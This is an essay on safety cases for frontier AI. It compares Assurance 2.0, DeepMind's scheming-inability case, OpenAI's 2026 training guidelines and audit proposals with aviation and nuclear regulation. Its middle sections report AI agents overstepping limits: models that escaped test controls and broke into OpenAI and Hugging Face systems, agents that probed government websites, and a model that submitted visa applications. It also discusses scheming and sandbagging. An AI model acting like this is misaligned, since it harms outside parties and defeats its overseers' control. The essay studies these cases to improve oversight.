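Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is Assurance 2.0, a stricter way to write and check safety cases. It allows only five kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, replacing one claim with another, dividing a claim into parts, calculating a result, and attaching evidence. The smaller claims must together guarantee the larger one. In the cyber example, a low score does not guarantee that a model is harmless, so the writer must add the claims that the exercises represent real attacks and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. Readers can then see if either claim lacks support.

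In this method, anyone can attach a defeater to any part of the argument. A reviewer might write, "The testers gave the model too little computing power." The developer could answer with evidence that ten times as much made no difference. A developer with no answer must change the argument or have someone openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk. Answered defeaters stay on file so that a later reviewer can check whether the answer still holds for a new model. The cyber template is unfinished by these rules, as Goemans and colleagues would agree.

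Small doubts also accumulate. Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true and its writers are 95 per cent sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten claims are true is about 60 per cent. A cautious method is to add the doubts, which gives a total of up to 50 per cent. To keep that total below 5 per cent, the writers would have to be more than 99.5 per cent sure of each claim on average. Goemans and colleagues treated each claim as either true or false, and acknowledged this as a weakness.

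Assurance 2.0 also addresses how much a piece of evidence should change a reviewer's mind. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model can help with an attack, and the model then fails the exercises. If a model without the ability would fail 95 per cent of the time and a model with it only 5 per cent, the reviewer should now be 95 per cent sure that the model is incapable. But if poor testing or sandbagging would make a capable model fail half the time, the same result should make the reviewer only about 66 per cent sure.

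The hardest requirement is that a finished case be "indefeasible", meaning that its reviewers can't think of any new information that would change the conclusion. Aircraft engineers can approach this standard because they understand their designs. For frontier AI, whether a case meets it depends heavily on the reviewers' imagination, because researchers keep discovering new ways that tests can mislead them.

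Six people tried the method on a published safety case from Google DeepMind, each working about one day a week for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports their review of the company's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind had argued that the model would need both awareness of its situation and as much skill at stealth as the best humans, and that it did not have enough of either.

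The reviewers challenged the assumption about stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. In each case a bad change passed through ordinary checks without anyone hiding it, so the reviewers reasoned that an AI system with the right access might not need exceptional stealth. The CrowdStrike example is strong, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as the threshold for severe harm.

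The reviewers rated DeepMind's tests as moderate evidence that the model performed poorly on those tasks, and only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They also couldn't tell which parts of Google would use the model, or whether the company had based any decision on the safety case. DeepMind may have meant the case as research, in which case the reviewers held it to a standard DeepMind was not trying to meet. They praised the company for publishing enough for others to criticise the work.

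Their review shows that outsiders can find important gaps with about four person-months of work and little help from the developer. It is less informative about Assurance 2.0, because one of the method's inventors took part and nobody reviewed the same case with another method for comparison. The two people who formally weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable for their own thinking but its outputs not directly useful.

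### Nimrod and "paper safety"

The York researchers judge AI safety cases against established practice, which has also failed badly. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

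Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. The safety case did not identify the risk of fuel reaching a hot air duct, which was the most likely cause of the fire. Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident, and warned of a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

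Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the task of showing a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, because people tend to look for evidence that it is safe and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. The Nimrod team fits her description well, since it began by assuming that the aircraft was safe.

Defenders of safety cases have accepted much of this. Tim Kelly, the York engineer who developed Goal Structuring Notation, complained in 2008 about "shelf-ware", safety cases that nobody consults once they are finished. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance, and designed defeaters to counter them. They also recommend counter-cases, in which someone argues that the system is dangerous. The DeepMind reviewers wrote three counter-cases and said they had followed Leveson's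 advice.

According to Feakins and colleagues, Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases", but the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. They criticise Clymer's paper for suggesting that regulators review risk cases alongside safety cases, when Haddon-Cave meant one to replace the other. The York researchers seem too attached to the history here. Even if "risk case" is the wrong name, having a separate team argue that an AI system is dangerous directly addresses Leveson's objection.

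Another defence of safety cases is that they work in practice. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. The practitioners' opinion deserves some weight, though people who have spent years working with a method are unlikely to call it ineffective. Major accidents are too rare to settle the question by simply comparing industries that use safety cases with those that don't. There is a similar shortage of evidence for Leveson's criticism, because confirmation bias can also affect a hazard analysis by the developer's own staff.

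Language models make paper safety easier to produce, the problem Guerra and Khlaaf raised about nuclear licensing documents. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note that a good safety case used to be enough evidence that its writers understood the system. They propose that whoever approves a release should also have to show that they understand the system, by explaining the case, predicting how the system would behave in new conditions, challenging weak points and saying what they do not understand. They devised such tests for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but have not yet tried them on a real decision-maker.

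## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs in 2026

OpenAI's plan to write safety cases for training runs is the most concrete attempt by an AI company to adopt the practice. OpenAI published guidelines for these safety cases on 28 September 2026, about two months after its models broke out of a test.

### The break-in and the pauses

In July, OpenAI was testing unreleased models with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models got past their controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its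 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company's largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability in its risk framework.

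A second pause followed in September, after the company's agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, so OpenAI published the guidelines while its most capable models were idle.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for the August pause but did not count it as the system working. An airline that grounds its fleet after an accident has acted responsibly, but it still has to show that the aircraft are safe to fly again, which is what a safety case is meant to do.

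### A written argument before training continues

OpenAI wants its staff to complete structured safety documentation before they start or continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says this documentation may fall short of a safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star we are building towards". It expects to have difficulty making its safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

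The documentation has to cover training, containment and monitoring, as 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. During training, OpenAI wants to find and repair exercises that a model could pass by cheating, and to track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. This tracking could expose some of the hidden failures that worried the refinery engineer. Red teams should keep attacking the barriers around the model, and monitoring should catch nearly all the known kinds of misbehaviour, though the unknown kinds matter too, as the July break-in showed.

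A training run is more like a test flight than an airline service, because the public is not yet using the product but an accident can still hurt people outside the company. An American manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the FAA to fly a prototype, and the certificate limits where and how the aircraft may fly. OpenAI's documentation, by contrast, goes to its own managers.

Its timing addresses part of the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start too late. But reinforcement learning usually comes after the main stage of training, and by then the developer has chosen most of the data.

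### Dissent and vetoes

After the training team finishes its argument, someone from another team writes a "dissent report", looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must respond. British nuclear operators similarly have staff who did not write a safety case assess it before the company relies on it. Such review is a sensible remedy for the confirmation bias that Leveson described.

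The dissenter still works for the company that wants to train the model. Nuclear operators have the same problem, which is one reason the regulator also examines important cases. OpenAI also needs dissenters with enough time and standing to object. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. Those groups may do the work well, but they also have other duties.

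The argument then goes to several senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. This is a change from the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which an internal advisory group recommended safeguards and the company's leaders could reject its advice.

US airlines divide authority in a similar way. The captain and a dispatcher on the ground must both agree that a flight is safe before it leaves, so either can stop it. The second opinion is useful because the dispatcher often has information about weather and routes that the captain lacks.

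OpenAI's vetoes will help less if the reviewers all make the same mistake. Suppose each of three reviewers would notice a serious flaw half the time. All three would miss it one time in eight if they judged independently, but half the time if they relied on the same wrong estimate of the model's abilities. Pachocki's account of July suggests that this kind of mistake is realistic, and the chief scientist is one of the people with a veto.

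OpenAI also plans to use performance reviews to hold the leaders in charge of a run accountable for the safety argument and the response to any incident. Airlines similarly have to name an executive accountable for safety. Leaders who expect to be penalized for incidents may avoid classifying problems as incidents. OpenAI could reduce that risk by judging them mainly on how quickly they disclose and fix problems.

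### When nobody answers an alarm

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity for every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding concerning activity.

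For the most urgent alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they could not, OpenAI "expected" them to pause the activity. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first detected a problem.

The September guidelines rely less on people. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time limit, the affected run should pause automatically. Many trains have a similar device, which applies the brakes when the driver stops responding. The automatic pause protects against inattention but not bad judgement, because an engineer could acknowledge the alert promptly and wrongly decide it was harmless.

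Nuclear designers rely on people even less at the start of an accident. When pressure or another measurement crosses a set limit, a protection system shuts down the reactor without waiting for a decision. British and German designers have traditionally assumed that operators will not intervene for the first 30 minutes, so automatic systems must keep the plant safe during that time. OpenAI gave its staff 30 minutes to decide whether they had an emergency.

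Stopping a run at every alert would be difficult because misbehaviour is harder to measure than a physical quantity such as pressure. A company that monitored 10 million agent sessions a day and wrongly raised an urgent alert in only 1 in 100,000 would have 100 false alarms a day. If every false alarm stopped a run, researchers would push for less sensitive detectors, and if none did, staff would learn to ignore the alarms.

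The time limit should therefore depend on how quickly an agent could do serious damage, as Carlucci and colleagues proposed. OpenAI could publish how many urgent alerts turn out to be false and how long its staff take to act on the real ones. It has published that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A British safety engineer would ask how much this use of computing power reduces risk.

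### Records and investigations

Several of the remaining guidelines have close counterparts in aviation and nuclear power. 卜 describes most of them, and *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds the rule on tracing a model's output.

| What OpenAI's guidelines call for | Closest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unalterable records of what agents do in training, tests and internal use | Flight recorders | Accident investigators take charge of a flight recorder, while OpenAI keeps its own records |
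| A way to trace where a misaligned model's output went, such as into another model's training data | Records that trace aircraft parts | A mechanic can replace a bad part, but removing its influence on a trained model is harder |
| A plan to pause every affected run when a new flaw undermines the safety argument | Grounding a type of aircraft | The FAA can order a grounding, while OpenAI decides for itself |
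| Enough access for auditors to check the argument | Inspectors based at American nuclear plants | The inspectors work for the regulator |
| Published findings and remedies after a serious incident | Reports by the NTSB | The NTSB is independent of the companies it investigates |

The difference in the last row matters because investigations can embarrass the organisations involved. On 4 August 2026, air traffic controllers in Washington allowed the US president's helicopter and a jet to take off at the same time, though no accident followed. Neither the controllers nor the helicopter's pilots could stop the NTSB from publishing a preliminary report 23 days later. The NTSB reported that the two groups had met a week before the incident to discuss communication failures and had agreed on an alternative method, which also failed on the day (Funk, 2026, *Controllers warned Marine One pilots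 about communication issues week before dual takeoff*).

OpenAI promises to publish its conclusions when an investigation ends and to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible. It will also let employees request the original records and samples from the misaligned model. That should make it harder for managers to settle on a convenient explanation, at least inside the company.

AI investigators can repeat the event they are studying, whereas crash investigators can't repeat a flight in better weather to test whether the weather caused the crash. The guidelines call for experiments in which researchers run a model from the same point many times, or remove one part of its training, to find out what caused the misbehaviour.

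### No regulator for the run and no stated limit

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet Californian and European law. But its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to those it uses internally. No regulator has to approve the safety argument for a training run before the run begins.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, points out that employees decided how to test the models in July, whether to supervise them, and how soon to resume after only partly fixing the problems. The OpenAI nonprofit kept control over safety decisions after the restructuring, and the coalition wants it to answer for them. A nonprofit board could be a useful check, though it is part of the organisation it oversees.

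OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules and supports California bills on independent assessment and standards for AI auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argues that a government could assess the roughly five frontier developers, and might do so faster and more independently than new private firms. With so few companies, one expert agency could know each of them well.

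Even an excellent regulator would need a standard to apply. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" certain risks but gives no figure for what is sufficient. A later proposal would require developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time AI crosses an agreed threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves open both the threshold and what a company must do to pass.

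OpenAI now has some experience of escapes, so it could start by setting a limit on them. For example, it might require that fewer than 1 in 1,000 serious attempts to break out of a training environment succeed. By the formula for failure-free testing, its red teams would need to make about 3,000 realistic attempts without a success to support that claim with 95 per cent confidence. They would have to repeat the tests for a more capable model, which might find routes the earlier one missed. The limit would give a reviewer a definite reason to veto a run, though the public still would not know how likely a catastrophe is.

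### What became a requirement in November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, turned some of these ideas into operating rules. OpenAI must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. A central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

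The 35-second limit covers only the last part of the delay, because somebody must first notice the problem and give the order. Another rule deals with the earlier part by stopping a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This automatic stop is much closer to a reactor's protection system. It is easier to establish whether a computer has contacted the internet than whether a model has bad intentions, so the company can act without a debate.

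Removing internet access is also good safety engineering, because engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to adding an alarm that warns of it. The protection is incomplete, since a model might still damage OpenAI's internal systems or find an unexpected connection to the internet.

The November document also added safety cases to OpenAI's process. The company does not appear to have published a complete one for any training run, so outsiders can judge the procedure but not how well OpenAI follows it. OpenAI recently announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* page. The system could supply evidence for a safety case, but the case would still need an argument.

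### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published more of their actual assessments than OpenAI. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), Anthropic's 2025 policy included an "affirmative case" for models that might pursue misaligned goals. This case was to identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic has since published risk reports on its models. In one, it disclosed that it had to rewind the training of its Mythos model because of a serious alignment mistake, as Mowshowitz notes. Safety engineers would value that disclosure because other developers can check whether they have made the same mistake.

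Anthropic's policy also has thresholds that trigger further action. In November 2026 the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI, according to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A threshold like this indicates when a company needs stronger protection, but it does not set how much risk may remain afterwards, a number the FAA does set for aircraft.

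DeepMind has published a full safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and outside reviewers criticised it. In September 2025 the company extended its safety-case reviews, which had covered external launches, to some large internal deployments. Under its 2025 framework, internal councils review the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. OpenAI's guidelines apply earlier in a model's life and are more specific about who can stop a training run. DeepMind's published case gives critics more evidence to challenge.

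The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in July and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the same month. A company can test its models for many dangerous abilities and still run one of those tests unsafely, which suggests that a good grade for evaluating models should not reassure anyone about the safety of the laboratory running the evaluations.

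### Robinson's case for redundancy

David Robinson, the former OpenAI transparency lead who resigned in October after three and a half years at the company, argued in *The Atlantic* for layered safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he considered the recent mistakes typical and blamed "the speed and flexibility with which people operate".

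The July test supports his call for redundancy. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' own safeguards and was not monitoring the one that escaped, so safety depended heavily on the barriers around them. Similarly, several safeguards were out of service at once at Bhopal. When certain safety equipment stops working at an American nuclear plant, operators must restore it within a fixed time or shut down the reactor, even if nothing else is wrong. An AI company could likewise forbid any test with reduced safeguards unless monitoring is running and the isolation has recently passed inspection.

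OpenAI has adopted part of this approach by designing its new network controls so that a single compromised program should not be enough to give a model unauthorised internet access. This resembles the FAA's rule that a single failure must not be catastrophic.

Redundancy will be harder to maintain as AI takes over the safeguards. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. That may be the only way to keep up with attackers that work at machine speed, but it makes common-cause failure more likely if the monitoring model and the model it monitors come from the same training process.

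### Who wrote the documents

No public evidence shows that safety engineers from aviation, nuclear power or other hazardous industries helped write OpenAI's 2026 documents. The August post lists only "OpenAI" as its author. The *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. This is a different kind of document from a hazard-analysis manual or a standard such as UL 4600. Such engineers may have advised the company privately, or may work there under other job titles.

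Their absence would help to explain why the guidelines are strongest on computer security and internal approval, which OpenAI's staff know well, and weakest on tolerable risk, though it may not be the only explanation. An experienced nuclear engineer would have asked for a limit on the risk of a model breaking out during training, but would have had no established figure to offer.

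## Peer inspection and incident reporting as models for AI companies

OpenAI's own staff challenge its safety arguments, and its leaders decide whether a training run continues. Nuclear operators and airlines face more outside checks. Engineers from other utilities inspect American reactors, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots, and an independent board investigates crashes. Several proposals would create similar institutions for AI companies.

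### Inspection by other nuclear operators

In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. The core was unharmed because the reactor was at low power and somebody noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could damage the core, but the company sent no new instructions to its other customers, including the owner of Three Mile Island.

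After the accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence, and in 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes engineers from other utilities, who watch operators at work, follow maintenance crews and interview managers. They compare the plant with the best in the industry, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks that it meets the legal minimum. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It also circulates lessons from incidents so that operators at every plant learn of warnings like the one in 1977.

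INPO does not publish the ratings, but chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare with everyone else's. They have good reason to care about another company's weak plant, because an accident anywhere could turn the public against all reactors, and federal law makes every operator contribute to the damages, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that its inspections also affect what a plant pays the industry's mutual insurer for coverage.

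The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much this pressure depends on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's two top executives soon left.

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. In 1980 a typical reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by the late 1990s that had fallen to less than once a year. Plants' output rose from under 60 per cent of the maximum to about 90 per cent. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC imposed new rules on training and equipment over the same period, and owners earn more from a plant that keeps running.

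INPO's inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner liner to hold back the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, though both INPO and the NRC had visited the plant. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant's owner postpone an inspection largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

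### Pilots' reports and crash investigations

Aviation had a warning similar to the one at Davis-Besse. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to tell other airlines. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

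The FAA set up a confidential reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the scheme since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may call to ask for details. They then remove anything that could identify the person and add the report to a public database. If somebody broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA usually does not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

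The reports are useful for discovering hazards, but they don't reliably measure how common those hazards are, because nobody knows how many similar events go unreported. They also do not oblige anyone to act. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that flight data already available to the FAA showed more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners around that airport in just over three years, but the agency had not removed the danger.

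The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. That lets it criticise the FAA as well as airlines. It cannot write rules or fine anyone, and people suing for damages cannot use its conclusions about the cause as evidence. Manufacturers and airlines help with the technical work, because they know the equipment best, but the board writes the findings.

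The NTSB's weakness is that the FAA can be slow to follow its recommendations. After a fuel tank exploded on a TWA jumbo jet in 1996, the board recommended making the vapour in such tanks less flammable. The FAA did not require this until 2008.

In the late 1990s, American airlines, manufacturers and the FAA used accident findings and flight data to choose safety improvements, aiming to cut the risk of death on airline flights by 80 per cent in ten years. They reported a reduction of 83 per cent. Part of this came from better equipment, such as systems that warn pilots of high ground, but investigations had helped to show which equipment was needed.

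### Prescribing the method or setting the goal

A regulator can tell a company what to do or what to achieve. The FAA does both for emergency exits. One rule limits the distance between neighbouring exits on the same side of an airliner's cabin to 60 feet, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. Another requires that everyone be able to leave the aircraft within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. This leaves the cabin design to the manufacturer, but somebody has to decide whether a test with healthy volunteers represents a real evacuation.

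Britain's offshore oil regulations let the operator choose its precautions but require it to defend them in a safety case. This suits a technology that changes quickly, because the regulator does not need a new rule for every design. However, the regulator must be skilled enough to find the flaws in the operator's argument. A small company may prefer a fixed rule, since following one is cheaper than writing a safety case.

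A prescriptive rule for AI might require two separate systems to monitor every training run, but developers could meet it with two monitors built from the same model. A goal such as limiting successful escapes to 1 in 1,000 serious attempts is closer to what the public cares about, but someone has to judge whether the red team's attempts were realistic.

### Three proposals

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, four from each. It concludes that industry groups can use companies' expertise well without overburdening them, and it offers advice to both regulators and the groups. One such group is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several large developers and have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. The Forum therefore already does part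 of INPO's work, but it does not send engineers from one company to inspect and rate another.

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion piece for Live Science, Bhardwaj describes the largest AI companies as hostages of one another. If one of them releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take that as permission to do the same. Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential but wants the companies to act before they lose credibility, and offers the nuclear industry as a blueprint.

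The comparison leaves out a difference in incentives. A utility gains nothing when another company's reactor melts down, but an AI company might gain customers when a rival has to pause after an accident, at least until the public or the government turns against the whole industry.

The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), relies on auditors instead of peers. It proposes that outside experts examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The auditors would see confidential material such as training records and could interview staff. This access could fill the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found when they tried to work out from public documents who was responsible for what.

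Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

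Auditors would state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and the audit would expire automatically when any of those assumptions stopped being true. A new release or a serious incident would prompt another review. This approach suits AI better than INPO's two-year cycle, because a developer might replace its models several times in two years.

Choosing auditors is harder. INPO's visiting engineers know reactors because they run them, but an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would learn a direct competitor's secrets. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want alternatives to companies paying their own auditors, since a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who is too critical. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while earning more from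 Enron for other services than for the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI.

### Duties and promises in late 2026

AI companies now have some legal duties and have promised to do more. The main arrangements differ in how they treat incidents and outside inspection:

| Arrangement | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside inspection | Legal force |
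|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Not required | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Annual audit from January 2028 | In force from January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | A voluntary way to meet binding duties |
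| White House accord | None in the accord | Companies to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that because the companies have most of the technical knowledge, the state lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they say. This resembles British goal-setting, except that the state has not set the goal.

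The law's treatment of incidents is further from aviation's. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A similar rule in aviation would have excluded the United crew's account of missing the mountain. The EU code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so it comes closer to covering such events, though it is less clear how it applies to unreleased models.

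Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. These penalties are small for companies of that size. The audits check compliance, so an auditor could find that a company had followed a weak plan.

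In the White House accord of September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reported that President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies have since agreed to deadlines for hiring auditors, but not for finishing an audit.

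The federal task force behind these deadlines has also told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). This is the kind of near miss that a reporting system should collect. But reporting to a task force led by the director of national intelligence is different from reporting to NASA in confidence, and an engineer who had made an embarrassing mistake might well keep quiet.

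California may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November, sets out recommendations that would have the state set minimum standards, require independent testing both during training and before release, widen incident reporting, and let officials order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not yet law. California does not yet require audits, but it is already building an auditing profession through two bills the governor has signed, which create a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors.

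No government has given an independent body like the NTSB the job of investigating AI incidents. Such a body may be the easiest of the missing institutions to copy. Its investigators would need access to the company's records and the right to publish what they find, but competitors would not have to cooperate and regulators would not have to agree on tolerable risk.

### How far reactors resemble AI models

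The United States has 94 reactors, according to Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). All of them use ordinary water to cool the core, and most have run for decades. An engineer from one plant can therefore recognise a problem at another, and a lesson about a valve stays useful for years. AI developers also use similar designs and training methods, but a developer may not know whether a lesson from last year's model applies to this year's.

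Competition is probably a larger problem. When INPO began, most utilities were local monopolies and lost no customers by sharing what they knew. Many plants have sold electricity in competitive markets since the 1990s, and INPO has survived, so competition does not make cooperation impossible. But a detailed account of why a model misbehaved might reveal how its developer trained it, whereas a safer way to maintain a pump does not help a rival sell better electricity. RAND compared seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical plants, and reports that competitive pressure raises doubts about whether AI companies can regulate themselves.

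The small number of AI companies would also make reports hard to keep anonymous. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a few companies train frontier models. A report about an AI agent that applied for visas would identify its developer to anyone who followed the news. A confidential system for AI could still protect the employee who reported the problem, even if readers guessed the company.

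*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, many of them about weapons and treaties. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, is harder to detect, and is developing quickly in an uncertain direction. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. This is a good reason to study INPO, though not to copy it.

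### When cooperation breaks competition law

American antitrust law bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can usually share a warning about a dangerous flaw. An agreement to delay new models until everyone has better safeguards is legally riskier, because it limits what customers can buy.

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. A society of professional engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

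Safety experts can also use their position to harm a competitor. In the 1970s an official at a maker of boiler safety devices sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped obtain a letter from the society suggesting that a smaller rival's device was unsafe, and his company's salespeople showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable. An AI inspection body run by the largest developers would face the same temptation whenever it assessed a newcomer.

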